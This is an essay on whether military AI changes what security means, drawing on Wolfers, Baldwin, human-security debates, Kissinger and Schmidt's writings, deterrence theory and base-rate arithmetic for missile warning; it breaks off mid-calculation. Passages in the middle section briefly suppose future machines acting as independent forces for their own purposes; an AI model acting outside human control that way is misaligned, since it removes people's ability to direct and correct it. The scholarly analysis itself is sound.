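# Does military AI change what security means?

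## What security means and what military AI does

Military AI is software that performs perception, prediction, planning or control tasks for armed forces. It picks out vehicles in drone footage, proposes targets to commanders, steers aircraft and plans supply runs. Most of it today relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, cites estimates that worldwide spending on military AI rose from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* lists AI and autonomous systems among the technologies that will decide the future of military power.

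Some strategists argue that AI changes what security is, as well as how states get it. To judge that claim, we first need to say what security meant before AI. Scholars of international relations have argued over this since the early Cold War, disputing whether poverty, epidemics and the climate count as security issues. Much of what they worked out also applies to AI.

### An ambiguous symbol

In the early 1950s, American politicians and scholars often justified their foreign policies by appeal to national security. Arnold Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, observed in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that people argued in these terms even about the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route with a plainly economic purpose. Its defenders spoke mainly of its value in wartime, and some opponents answered that an enemy could attack it. Wolfers worried that the phrase let people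 put an attractive label on whatever policy they already favoured. He thought it still had some meaning, since people roughly understand a complaint that the government neglects national security. But two countries can both pursue security and do opposite things, one building up arms and alliances while the other stays strictly neutral, so the word alone gives a policy-maker little guidance.

Wolfers defined security as some degree of protection for values a nation had already acquired. He borrowed from the journalist Walter Lippmann the idea that a nation is secure to the extent that it need not give up core values to avoid a war, and could keep them by winning one. On this view, security is a matter of degree, like wealth, and rises and falls with a nation's ability to deter or defeat an attack.

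Wolfers then distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to acquired values, from subjective security, the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A country's fear often doesn't match the danger it faces. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees because of the exceptional danger it said it faced. Other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of how safe France was. The United States, by contrast, underestimated its danger. It had long been out of reach of any probable attack, and its government and people were slow to notice when this changed. Wolfers added that nobody can objectively measure the chance of a future attack, and that only hindsight can sometimes show how far a government's fear differed from the danger. The same limits apply to any threat estimate a machine produces.

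### A definition and seven questions

Forty-five years later, David Baldwin's *The concept of security* (1997) revised this definition, replacing the "absence of threats" with "a low probability of damage to acquired values", meaning things an actor already has and values. Baldwin used earthquakes to explain the change. Building codes don't make earthquakes less likely, but they make people safer because fewer houses collapse.

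Baldwin gives no formula, but for any one kind of event the arithmetic is simple:

P(damage) = P(event) × P(damage, given the event)

A building code lowers the chance of damage in an earthquake, and a bomb shelter does the same in an attack. Deterrence lowers the chance that an attack happens at all, by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. All three count as security policy under the same definition, although only deterrence works by influencing an enemy's decisions.

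Baldwin thinks two questions are enough to define security: security for whom, and for which values? Five more questions make it possible to compare policies.

| Question | What the answer settles | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | The referent object, meaning whoever or whatever the policy should protect | A person, a state, the international system, humanity |
| For which values? | The things whose loss would count as damage | Independence and territory by tradition; Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, added economic relations on reasonable terms |
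| How much? | The level of risk that the actor will live with | Zero risk is out of reach for everyone |
| From what threats? | The sources of possible damage | "The Communist threat" could mean armies, ideas or trade |
| By what means? | The tools | Arms, neutrality, treaties, building codes |
| At what cost? | What the actor gives up in exchange | Money for frigates cannot also pay for scholarships |
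| Over what time? | The period in which the policy has to work | A fierce dog and a big gun keep the neighbours out tonight; befriending them may work better over the years |

Not everyone accepts that security is a matter of degree. The American general Jacob Devers insisted that a country that is only half secure is not secure at all. Baldwin disagreed and treated security like other goods with diminishing returns, where the more a country has, the less an extra unit is worth. He observed that prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they went out for food. He therefore kept phrases such as "core values" and "vital interests" out of the definition, because using them settles how much security matters before anyone has weighed it against other goals. Governments still use such phrases. The White House, for example, says the purpose of national security policy is to protect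 "core national interests".

Baldwin included subjective security by letting an actor count peace of mind among the values it wants to protect. This is perhaps a little too neat, because it treats a mistaken belief about danger as one more thing that danger can damage. But it still distinguishes safety from fear, so a state can be both safe and frightened.

Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, doubted that any fixed definition of security could succeed. He called security an "essentially contested concept", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined for value-laden concepts whose correct use no argument or evidence could settle. Baldwin gave two replies. First, Gallie's contested concepts name achievements, as "champion" does in sport, but a state can have more security than another without being better, just as it can have more land. Second, Gallie required each side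 to defend its own version of the concept, but most writers on security had offered no definition or ignored everyone else's. The second reply describes the literature of 1997 and could fail if writers began to debate their definitions. The first is stronger, though Baldwin conceded that neorealists, who make security the highest goal of every state, might reject it. He claimed only to improve on current usage, which is enough for testing whether something has changed.

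### From the state to people, and from armies to everything else

For most of the Cold War, the academic field of security studies had little use for such definitions because it studied war. *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (Stephen Walt, 1991) defined the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. The main problem in its "Golden Age", from about 1955 to 1965, was how a state could use nuclear weapons as instruments of policy when any nuclear exchange risked catastrophe. Strategists answered with theories of deterrence, which relied on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. An enemy that expects retaliation gains nothing by striking first. Strategic stability, a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first even in a crisis, is based on the same idea.

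Critics challenged this narrow field in two ways. *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies* (Krause and Williams, 1996) distinguishes broadening the idea of security, by adding dangers such as economic decline, environmental damage and migration, from deepening it, by shifting the focus from the state down to the individual or up to the whole globe. The United Nations' *Human Development Report 1994* did both under the name of human security. It grouped threats under seven headings (economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political) and said that the concept of security "must thus change urgently in two basic ways": from territory to people, and from armaments to sustainable human development.

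That demand looks more modest next to the seven questions, because it gives new answers to two of them, "for whom?" and "by what means?". Baldwin complained that arguments of this kind were "cloaking normative and empirical debate in conceptual rhetoric". When people who disagree about whom to protect, or about which danger is largest, present this as a disagreement over the meaning of a word, it looks deeper than it is and becomes harder to settle. He held that economic, environmental and military security are all forms of security, just as voting power and military power are both forms of power. He allowed that the world might well need a moral or political breakthrough, but he didn't think this required a new concept.

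Walt opposed the widening for a different reason. He argued that if poverty and AIDS count as security issues, so do pollution, child abuse and recessions, and the field loses its coherence while war remains as dangerous as ever. This is a reasonable worry about how to divide up academic work, but it has little bearing on what security is. Walt also accepted that military power is not the only source of national security.

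Krause and Williams argued that the narrow view's focus on protecting the state rests on political choices that its defenders pass off as neutral observation. They pointed to the political scientist Marc Levy, who conceded that environmental hazards could harm human well-being but did not count them as security issues, because he had already defined security as a nation's safety from what foreigners do. *Critique of Renaissance of Security Studies*, a reply to Walt, makes the related point that how analysts define security problems determines what they think important. Both criticisms apply more to Walt than to Baldwin, who deliberately left the question "for whom?" open. But they are also a reason to treat any new answer to that question as important, since the people it leaves out may get no protection.

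### Three degrees of change

Baldwin's complaint suggests a way to sort claims that an invention has transformed security. Such a claim can mean any of three things, and some are much larger changes than others.

The smallest change is a new means to the same end. When an army replaces observers with radar, only the answer to "by what means?" changes. A larger change alters the answer to at least one of the other six questions, as when a government protects different people, worries about different dangers, or accepts a risk that it used to refuse. Changes in the answers to "for whom?" and "for which values?" are the most fundamental of these, because those two questions define the concept. With the largest change, the definition no longer fits, so no set of answers to the seven questions describes the case.

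The seven questions may be so broad that they fit any case, which would make them useless as a test. The report therefore needs to specify in advance what would make the definition fail. The definition fails if any of three things is missing: an actor that values something, things that the actor already has, and damage whose likelihood can rise or fall. The first requirement will matter if anyone proposes to protect machines.

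At least one existing idea of security falls outside Baldwin's definition, which covers only keeping what one has. Ken Booth, a leading figure of the "Welsh School" of security studies, equated security with emancipation, which he explained as freeing people from the constraints that stop them doing what they would freely choose (quoted in an essay on the website E-International Relations). A woman who gains the vote for the first time is freer, but she has acquired something new, so emancipation is a rival concept. Human security is a borderline case. The United Nations wrote of people being fairly confident that the opportunities they have today will not be totally lost tomorrow, which fits Baldwin's definition almost word for word. Safety from chronic hunger fits less easily for someone who has never had enough to eat, unless we count her health and her life as what she already has and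 stands to lose.

### Ebola and the climate

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is a good test case. By September 2014 the number of cases was doubling every three weeks. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) records that the Council unanimously declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. According to Global Observatory, the Council had never before said this of a health issue.

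The values at stake were familiar. The Council feared that the Ebola outbreak would undo the gains of peacebuilding in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea and lead to civil unrest. The threat was unusual, and so were the tools. The Council asked for field hospitals, laboratories and airlift, and for an end to the travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries. Ebola therefore changed the answer to "from what threats?" and the means of responding, but it didn't change the definition of security, which already covered threats without intentions, such as earthquakes.

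Climate change fared worse in the Council. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed making climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* reports that twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against and China abstained. Russia's vote counted as a veto. Its delegate made an empirical objection, that instability in particular countries has complex causes and that the draft drew attention away from them. India objected to using the Council, which it said neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. China granted that the climate could affect peace but wanted to avoid "securitization", the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. It called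 cutting emissions the most important step. Niger's delegate asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. The dispute was about causes, institutions and money, and in the UN's summary of the meeting nobody proposes a different meaning for "security".

American policy shows how quickly such answers can change. *A Strategic Blind Spot*, from the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank, notes that the US defence department treated climate change as a "threat multiplier" for years. In its strategy, the White House now rejects "climate change" and "Net Zero" as disastrous ideologies. But its idea of security still extends beyond military threats, and it promises in the same strategy to protect Americans from fentanyl precursors, industrial espionage, the loss of industry and foreign propaganda.

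A changed answer can still matter a great deal. The United Nations recalled Albert Einstein's verdict on atomic energy, "Everything changed", which was hardly an exaggeration in practice. Nuclear weapons altered the threats that states faced, the means they relied on and the consequences of a mistake. Yet Baldwin's definition of security applies as well to a nuclear-armed state as to a householder with a guard dog. If AI turns out to affect security as much as nuclear weapons did, the change would be enormous, but the concept of security would remain the same.

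### What military AI consists of

Armed forces were experimenting with AI long before the current boom. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to plan the movement of personnel and supplies. The Belfer Center considers its use in the 1990s the first significant American use of AI in the field. Today's systems fall into four rough groups.

Sensing and warning systems search intercepted signals and data from cameras, radars and satellites for whatever matters to a commander. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used convolutional neural networks, a kind of program well suited to images, to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data. Ukraine has used MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence. The Belfer Center says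 the resulting knowledge of Russian positions made precise long-range strikes possible during the liberation of Kherson.

A decision-support system supplies assessments, options or target proposals while a human formally decides. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are examples; they process satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help with targeting. The line between sensing and decision support is blurry, because marking a truck as hostile, even when software does it, is already part of the targeting decision.

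An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone is not one, however advanced. The possibilities the Belfer Center describes include drone swarms that suppress an enemy's defences, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking and could reorder their targets as the fighting changes.

Language models are the newest kind of military AI. They learn from large amounts of text, answer questions, reason in words and can act through software. They are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Unlike Maven's image recognisers, the same language model can summarise reports, draft a plan and run a war game. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations by itself. According to the Belfer Center, Google,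 Meta and OpenAI banned military uses of their models but later dropped the bans, so smaller states can now license models they could not afford to build. A language model can also be part of a warning system, a decision aid or a weapon, so the four groups overlap.

The difference that matters most for later arguments, across all four, is whether a system follows rules that people wrote. A programmed system does. For example, an engineer who wants warning of a missile attack might write a rule that sounds an alarm if an object moves faster than a certain speed and its path ends on the country's territory. When the alarm sounds, someone can open the code and find the rule that set it off. DART was built in this older way.

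A learned system gets its rule from examples. Engineers collect, say, a hundred thousand aerial photographs, and people label the ones that show a missile launcher. The program uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of each photograph into a score between "launcher" and "no launcher". A training procedure compares the score with the label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times with more photographs. Language models learn in much the same way, with the next word of a text in place of the label.

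After training, there is no written rule for recognising a launcher. Whatever rule there is lies spread across the program's weights, where it is very hard to read. Engineers therefore test the program on photographs they kept out of the training and measure how often it is correct, perhaps 97 times in 100. That rate holds only as far as new photographs resemble the earlier ones. Snow, an unfamiliar vehicle or an enemy decoy built to fool the program can lower it, and nobody knows by how much until someone tries. Programmed systems also fail, sometimes just as badly, when whoever wrote the rules forgot a case, but an investigator can usually find the line where that case should have been.

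## The argument that non-human intelligence makes security something new

Henry Kissinger doubted that states could trust programs nobody can read in war, even programs that pass their tests, and still keep most of what they thought they knew about security. He had helped to shape that knowledge, first with the book that made his name, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), and then in the 1970s, when he negotiated limits on Soviet and American missiles as national security adviser and later secretary of state. Late in life he wrote about AI with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They published an essay in The Atlantic, *The Metamorphosis* (2019), and a book, *The Age of AI* (2021), which has a chapter on security and world order. Kissinger and Schmidt wrote a second book, *Genesis* (2024), with Craig Mundie, formerly of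 Microsoft, and it came out a year after Kissinger's death. Foreign Affairs published an essay by the three men the same year, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, came to a similar worry by studying minds (Anja Kaspersen interviewed him for Carnegie Council's *AI Warfare*, 2021). In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence*, he expected AI to matter first in tactics, with consequences for strategy. His book *I, Warbot* (2021) treats strategy as a contest in which each side guesses what the other wants, fears and will put up with. Payne asks when an intelligent machine would escalate a conflict, and how anyone might deter it. He thinks AI weapons are too useful for states to outlaw, so he proposes rules for them, including that a "warbot" should kill only the people its owner wants it to kill.

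Put together, these works make an argument in four steps, though none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. Security strategy has relied on opponents whose reasoning each side can reconstruct and whose weapons it can count.
2. Learned systems reach conclusions in ways that even their owners cannot fully reconstruct, and nobody can count software.
3. States will rely on such systems in matters of war.
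4. So security can no longer rest on reading an opponent's intentions and capabilities.

The steps leading up to the conclusion stay close to what the authors wrote, but they did not hold the conclusion itself consistently. In *The Metamorphosis* they wrote that hardly any of the strategic truths of the nuclear age would apply once AI played a significant part in national security. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* instead predicts weapons so precise and destructive that judging an adversary's intentions will matter more than ever in war, and more than judging its capabilities. The 2024 essay also expects countries to keep some stability, based on shared norms, as long as the major actors are human and AI only advises them. It expects the old balance of power to break down if AI becomes a practically independent political and military force.

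The texts therefore support a conditional claim. AI makes opponents harder to read, and it might make them unreadable if machines came to act for their own purposes. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, expects machines to do so eventually. He argues that the stirrup, firearms, industry and the atomic bomb all changed how people fought, but that people still made every decision. Future machines might make the decisions themselves, for their own purposes. He thought this unlikely within a decade or two of writing.

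### Opponents one could read

The argument starts from the Cold War. Missile silos and bombers are large, and by the 1970s both superpowers could count them from orbit. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, credits the absence of nuclear war to this kind of transparency and to constant contact between leaders. According to Gizmodo's article *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, *The Age of AI* argues that deterrence and disarmament also depend on predicting what the other side is thinking.

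The 2024 essay extends this picture to almost all of human history, claiming that each side could know with reasonable certainty where the enemy was and what it could do. This is hard to believe, and the essay's own examples count against it. In 1452 the emperor Constantine XI misjudged a giant cannon even though the Hungarian engineer who designed it had described it to him and offered it for the defense of Constantinople. Constantine turned him down, so the engineer took an improved design to the Ottoman sultan, whose army broke through the city's thousand-year-old walls in 55 days. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had to infer that the United States was building an atomic bomb from the fact that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission.

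Human opponents were also hard to read at the height of the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. There were about 42,000, and they had tactical nuclear warheads that Washington didn't know about. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained much of what both governments did in the crisis as the result of large organisations following their routines. Soviet crews left the missile sites uncamouflaged and laid them out much as they did at home, which helped American analysts to recognise them. There was no clever plan behind the missing camouflage. A bureaucracy can be as opaque as a neural network, and even its own leaders may not know why it did something.

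Kissinger and his co-authors could reply that this opacity had limits. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew that the other was afraid of nuclear war, and after the crisis their governments set up a hotline. An essay at Big Think similarly argues that rival commanders share a psychology because human brains evolved to find food, form coalitions and avoid lions, while a war machine's only goal would be to win. But the essay assumes that somebody would programme the machine with that goal. If so, an opponent can still try to read the people who chose it, who have fears and coalitions of their own. This leaves a more modest version of the opening step than the one in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. States have often misread each other, but they could draw on a shared human nature when they tried to understand each other.

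### When the owner does not know either

*The Metamorphosis* next relies on AlphaZero, a chess program. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games. It played against itself for less than a day and became the best chess player in the world. Grandmasters found some of its moves counterintuitive or wrong, and experts had to study them to find out why they worked. In a second example, some driverless cars at traffic lights began to inch forward as impatient drivers do, although none of their rules called for it.

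*The Age of AI* applies the same idea to weapons. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the book says that a state that builds or uses an AI-designed weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". This is the most original part of the argument, because earlier theories of deterrence focused on how well one side understood the other and mostly assumed that each side understood its own forces.

Even so, militaries have badly misunderstood their own weapons before. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep and often failed to explode, and for many months its designers blamed the submarine crews. The torpedo had a small number of faults, which stayed fixed once engineers had found and corrected them. A learned system, however, can fail on inputs unlike those it was tested on, and correcting its behaviour in one case can change it in others. Learned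 systems therefore make an old problem, knowing one's own weapons, harder and more lasting.

A different objection is that AlphaZero is a poor guide to the systems that states now buy. It learned without human games, while language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, presumably including work on strategy. In a crisis simulation that Payne ran in 2026, language models reasoned about each other's beliefs and intentions much as human strategists do. This weakens the claim that machine reasoning is alien. It does less to weaken the claim that owners cannot reconstruct that reasoning, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. A familiar tone could even make this problem worse if it persuades officers that they understand a system when they don't.

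AI weapons are also hard to count, because a copy of a program costs almost nothing and satellites cannot photograph it. States also have a reason to hide what they have. A missile still works after it has appeared in a parade, but an essay from the Hoover Institution explains that a state that discloses a cyber weapon almost certainly destroys its usefulness. *The Metamorphosis* makes the same point about AI, arguing that if an adversary's ignorance is an advantage, a state gives that advantage away by being open in negotiations. *The Age of AI* asks what superiority would mean, and how far behind a country would have to be before the gap mattered in a crisis.

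Some of what goes into AI, however, is easy enough to count. Computing power comes from chips in data centres, which need buildings and electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes a projection by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that with tighter export controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt had already argued in their 2024 essay that a larger model is not better at everything, and that many small ones might neutralise it as a swarm of drones might neutralise an aircraft carrier without sinking it. Counting chips therefore shows roughly what a rival could build, but not what it has built or how well that works. It is also uncertain whether inspectors could verify the number of chips.

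### What armed forces will hand over

States already rely on learned systems in war to some extent. Ferguson cites an American admiral who said that by May 2025 the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations. The Pentagon reported more than 2,000 strikes in the first four days of its 2026 war against Iran, in which Maven and Claude provided a live picture of the data. Ferguson, who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, nevertheless thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in that war. Fast targeting also used up scarce munitions quickly, and it offered no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines.

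Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology, gives a more general reason for doubt. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he contrasts AI's commercial success with the conditions of war. He returns to the argument in a short essay in the collection *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that machine learning makes prediction easier and so increases the demand for data and judgement. A bank predicting which borrowers will default has records of millions of loans and a clear definition of default. A general has few comparable wars to learn from, an enemy who is trying to mislead, and political leaders who may disagree about what counts as success. Even a fully automated drone needs somebody to write its targeting instructions and decide to send it. Lindsay concludes that AI makes military institutions more important.

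He also thinks that more rational equipment will not make soldiers more rational. They care about status, loyalty and revenge, as they do in the *Iliad*, and they will use AI for those purposes too. He quotes an officer with the call sign Ajax, the deputy commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion named after Achilles, who complained that his side was losing the electronic warfare fight.

This is a strong objection to the idea that machines will simply replace human strategists. It is weaker against the step as worded, which requires only that states rely on AI, because an army can rely heavily on software and still need people to set its aims. Lindsay's division of labour, with prediction for machines and judgement for people, also suits an image recogniser better than a language model, which will draft rules of engagement or recommend a war aim on request. A commander can reject the recommendation,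 but the machine will already have contributed to the judgement. Ingvild Bode, in the same collection, calls this distributed agency.

Old equipment also slows adoption. Jaworek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported that Schmidt himself said at an event that he was not very worried about AI in existing nuclear weapons systems because they still ran on floppy disks, though he expected modernisation to change this. The US Air Force had already replaced the disks in its nuclear command network in 2019, but the general point about slow replacement holds.

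The Hoover Institution essay also raises an objection from military history. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian, compared two marches on Moscow. Napoleon's army covered about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces covered about 10 in 1941. Dupuy cautiously inferred that better technology does not guarantee better results, because enemies can develop countermeasures in less time and for less money than the weapons took to develop. The comparison should make us sceptical of promises that AI will win wars quickly. It has little bearing on reliance, though, since the German army depended on its tanks regardless of how fast they advanced.

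### Who gains from calling it inevitable

*The Metamorphosis* calls the AI revolution "unstoppable" and warns that anyone who tried to halt it would surrender the future to bolder rivals. Raluca Csernatoni's essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* argues that such predictions mainly serve the large technology companies, which own the chips, data and software that a government will want once it believes that AI superiority decides wars. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a 2025 review in American Diplomacy, *Genesis* also warns about power in the hands of a few.

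In another essay in the collection, Elke Schwarz cites *Genesis* as an example of near-religious talk about AI, which swings between salvation and apocalypse. People who claim to know where AI will lead gain authority to say what governments should buy and fear. Schwarz adds that many of them help build the technology and have a financial stake in it. Marijn Hoijtink gives the example of Schmidt's company White Stork, which has tested AI-guided drone prototypes at the front in Ukraine. The country's minister for digital transformation wanted to turn Ukraine into the world's research laboratory. Hoijtink argues that failure does little to weaken this enthusiasm for experiments, because supporters can treat every failure as a lesson for the next experiment.

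This criticism doesn't refute the argument, since someone who sells drones may still be right about them. But it does make the "will" in "states will rely on such systems" less certain. Reliance depends on what governments choose to buy and permit, and if every defence ministry believes the prediction, that belief can help make it true. Kissinger and his co-authors seem to have accepted elsewhere that governments have a choice. *The Age of AI* urges rival powers to keep humans in control of irreversible decisions and to agree on ways of gaining time in a crisis, which makes sense only if governments can still decide how far to rely on machines.

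The critics' case also has a weakness. In 2025 Csernatoni dismissed fears of imminent human-level or superhuman AI as speculative and without robust scientific support. Less than a year later, as Ferguson recounts, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for its security. This one discovery doesn't show that Mythos is superintelligent, but it makes it much harder to dismiss claims about advanced AI as salesmanship.

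### Security without reading the opponent

Even if the first three steps are true, states don't necessarily lose the basis of their security, because much of it never depended on judging anyone's intentions. Baldwin's building codes and bomb shelters are examples, and so are spare power stations and scattered airfields, which reduce the damage from an attack whether a general or an algorithm ordered it.

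Deterrence needs more insight than a shelter does, but perhaps less than Kissinger and his co-authors supposed. Horowitz (2026) argues that the effect of AI on strategic stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If a country's submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, an enemy faces the same losses whatever software either side uses. The enemy's decision-makers, human or not, only have to take those losses into account. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that ignorance of an adversary's algorithms does make escalation more likely, but only after the two sides have begun to fight below the nuclear threshold. This danger is serious but specific, and it falls well short of a collapse of strategy. Schmidt told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward",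 but the lack of a theory does not change what security means.

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and imagines wars in which machines destroy machines, data centres matter more than territory, and a country surrenders when it can no longer protect its data centres. *Genesis* has a version of this idea, that armies may stop aiming at people who no longer affect the result. A *Book review* on LessWrong, an online forum, called it one of the few clear and novel things in the book. Ferguson expects the opposite, that more accurate weapons will kill more soldiers, and he points to the exceptionally high death rate at the front in Ukraine. Either way, a data centre is something a state already has and values, so losing it is damage in the ordinary sense.

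The essay also describes a possible future in which companies or religious movements take over the work of states, with users' loyalty in place of territory. That would change the answer to "security for whom?", but the cause would be a shift of power away from governments. This shift could happen even if every algorithm were transparent, so it doesn't support the argument that unreadable machines make security something new.

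### The last time everything changed

Strategists heard a similarly large claim about the atomic bomb. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, and added, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He reasoned that one atomic bomb could destroy a city, that no defence was likely to stop every bomb, and that a country that lost its cities would gain little from winning. A country's first task was therefore to make sure it could retaliate.

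Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that if two countries can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, extra weapons make neither safer, so both should become more cautious and have less reason to race. The United States and the Soviet Union did avoid war with each other, but they went on racing for decades, which is the main puzzle for anyone who believes in a nuclear revolution. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), explain the race by arguing that retaliatory forces are never permanently safe. Governments keep competing because a rival may learn to find and destroy those forces. John Mueller had argued in 1988 that the bomb was not needed to keep the peace, because the memory of the Second World War would have been enough. Kissinger, in his 1957 book, looked for ways to fight a limited nuclear war because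 he thought nobody would believe a threat of total destruction. Ferguson notes that academic theorists never accepted the idea of limited nuclear war, but that it became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe. Many planners went on looking for uses for weapons that Brodie thought had almost no use except to prevent war.

Nuclear weapons changed the means of security. They also changed how much security governments settled for, since governments came to live with a permanent risk of destruction that their predecessors would have found intolerable. Whether the definition of security failed too depends on which definition one starts from. Lippmann's test is whether a country can keep its core values by winning a war. Two countries that can destroy each other both fail that test, however peaceful their relations, so his definition arguably fails. Baldwin's still holds, even on Brodie's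 account of the change, because it leaves open what keeps damage unlikely.

The argument about AI looks similar. If it is right, states can no longer seek safety by counting an enemy's weapons and guessing its plans. That method has been so central to strategy since 1945 that losing it could feel like losing security itself, but it is only one way of being secure.

The comparison with the bomb may also overstate AI's importance, or at least mislead. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which armies put to many uses, than like any single weapon. Both transformed war, but hardly anyone thought they had changed what it meant to be safe. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, recalls that the best scientists and strategists spent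 the first decade after Hiroshima working out what the bomb meant. They could start from the undisputed fact that one bomb could destroy a city, but AI strategists have no comparable starting point. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds nothing in strategic studies yet that quite rivals the theory of nuclear deterrence. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI after interviews with senior national security leaders, report that AI's future characteristics are still unclear enough to allow radically different, and often incompatible, pictures of what states will face.

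## Threats identified by machines

Predictions about advanced AI differ too widely to settle whether it will change security, but armed forces were using machines to spot attacks long before AI. In 1940, British radar stations tracked approaching German bombers. Armed forces use both early-warning radar and modern image recognisers to find a few dangerous events among many harmless ones, which helps them answer Baldwin's question "from what threats?". Armies now apply machine-learning systems to people as well as to missiles.

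### From a signal to an alarm

A satellite that watches for the heat of rocket engines might send a series of infrared images to the ground, where a machine-learning program scores each bright spot between 0 and 1. A spot that brightens quickly, moves and burns for several minutes will probably score high, while a sunlit cloud should score low. An alarm sounds when a score passes a threshold that a person has set, such as 0.9.

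The score can be badly wrong if it is read as a probability. Launches are so rare that a program could be right almost every time by never reporting any, so engineers often train it on examples that include a much higher share of launches than occurs in reality. If half the training examples were launches, a score of 0.9 means that a launch is nine times as likely as a false signal when the two are equally common. But if only one bright spot in a million is a launch, the chance that a spot with the same score is a launch is about nine in a million.

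The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If p is the true probability of an attack, sounding the alarm does more good than harm on average when

p × (loss that a warning would prevent) > (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm)

For soldiers in a barracks, a false alarm wastes twenty minutes in a shelter. If their commander considers a missed missile 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound as soon as the probability of an incoming missile passes 1%. Nuclear retaliation should require near certainty, because a false alarm that sets it off could kill millions of people for nothing.

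American practice follows this logic. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 missile warning instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The instruction puts speed first for missiles aimed at troops in a region, which arrive within minutes, despite "the increased likelihood of false event reports". It allows little room for error in warnings of an attack on the United States itself. According to the instruction, the trade-off between detection and false reports can be adjusted, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated" because the northern lights or solar glare can resemble a launch. The procedures may have changed since 2011, but this trade-off applies to every detector, whether people programmed it or it learned from examples.

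Learned systems also lack a large collection of real nuclear attacks to train on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists a lack of good data among the obstacles to using AI in nuclear forces. Satellites record many real launches, from space missions and missile tests, so a program can learn from real data what a rocket looks like. But engineers have to simulate the attack itself, including how many missiles are launched, from where, and with what decoys. The simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and testing the program on more simulated attacks won't reveal what they forgot.

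In a later paper, SIPRI adds that AI may be good at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but can fail to infer thoughts and intentions from actions. Detecting a launch is mostly a physics problem, but recognising the start of a war also requires judging what another government intends.

### One real alarm in ninety

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with round figures that describe no actual system, that a warning system checks the sky every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 checks. A real attack has a chance of 1 in 1,000 in any year, and the system detects 99% of attacks. In an average year we should then expect:

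False alarms: 8,760 × 1/100,000 = 0.0876

Real alarms: 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099

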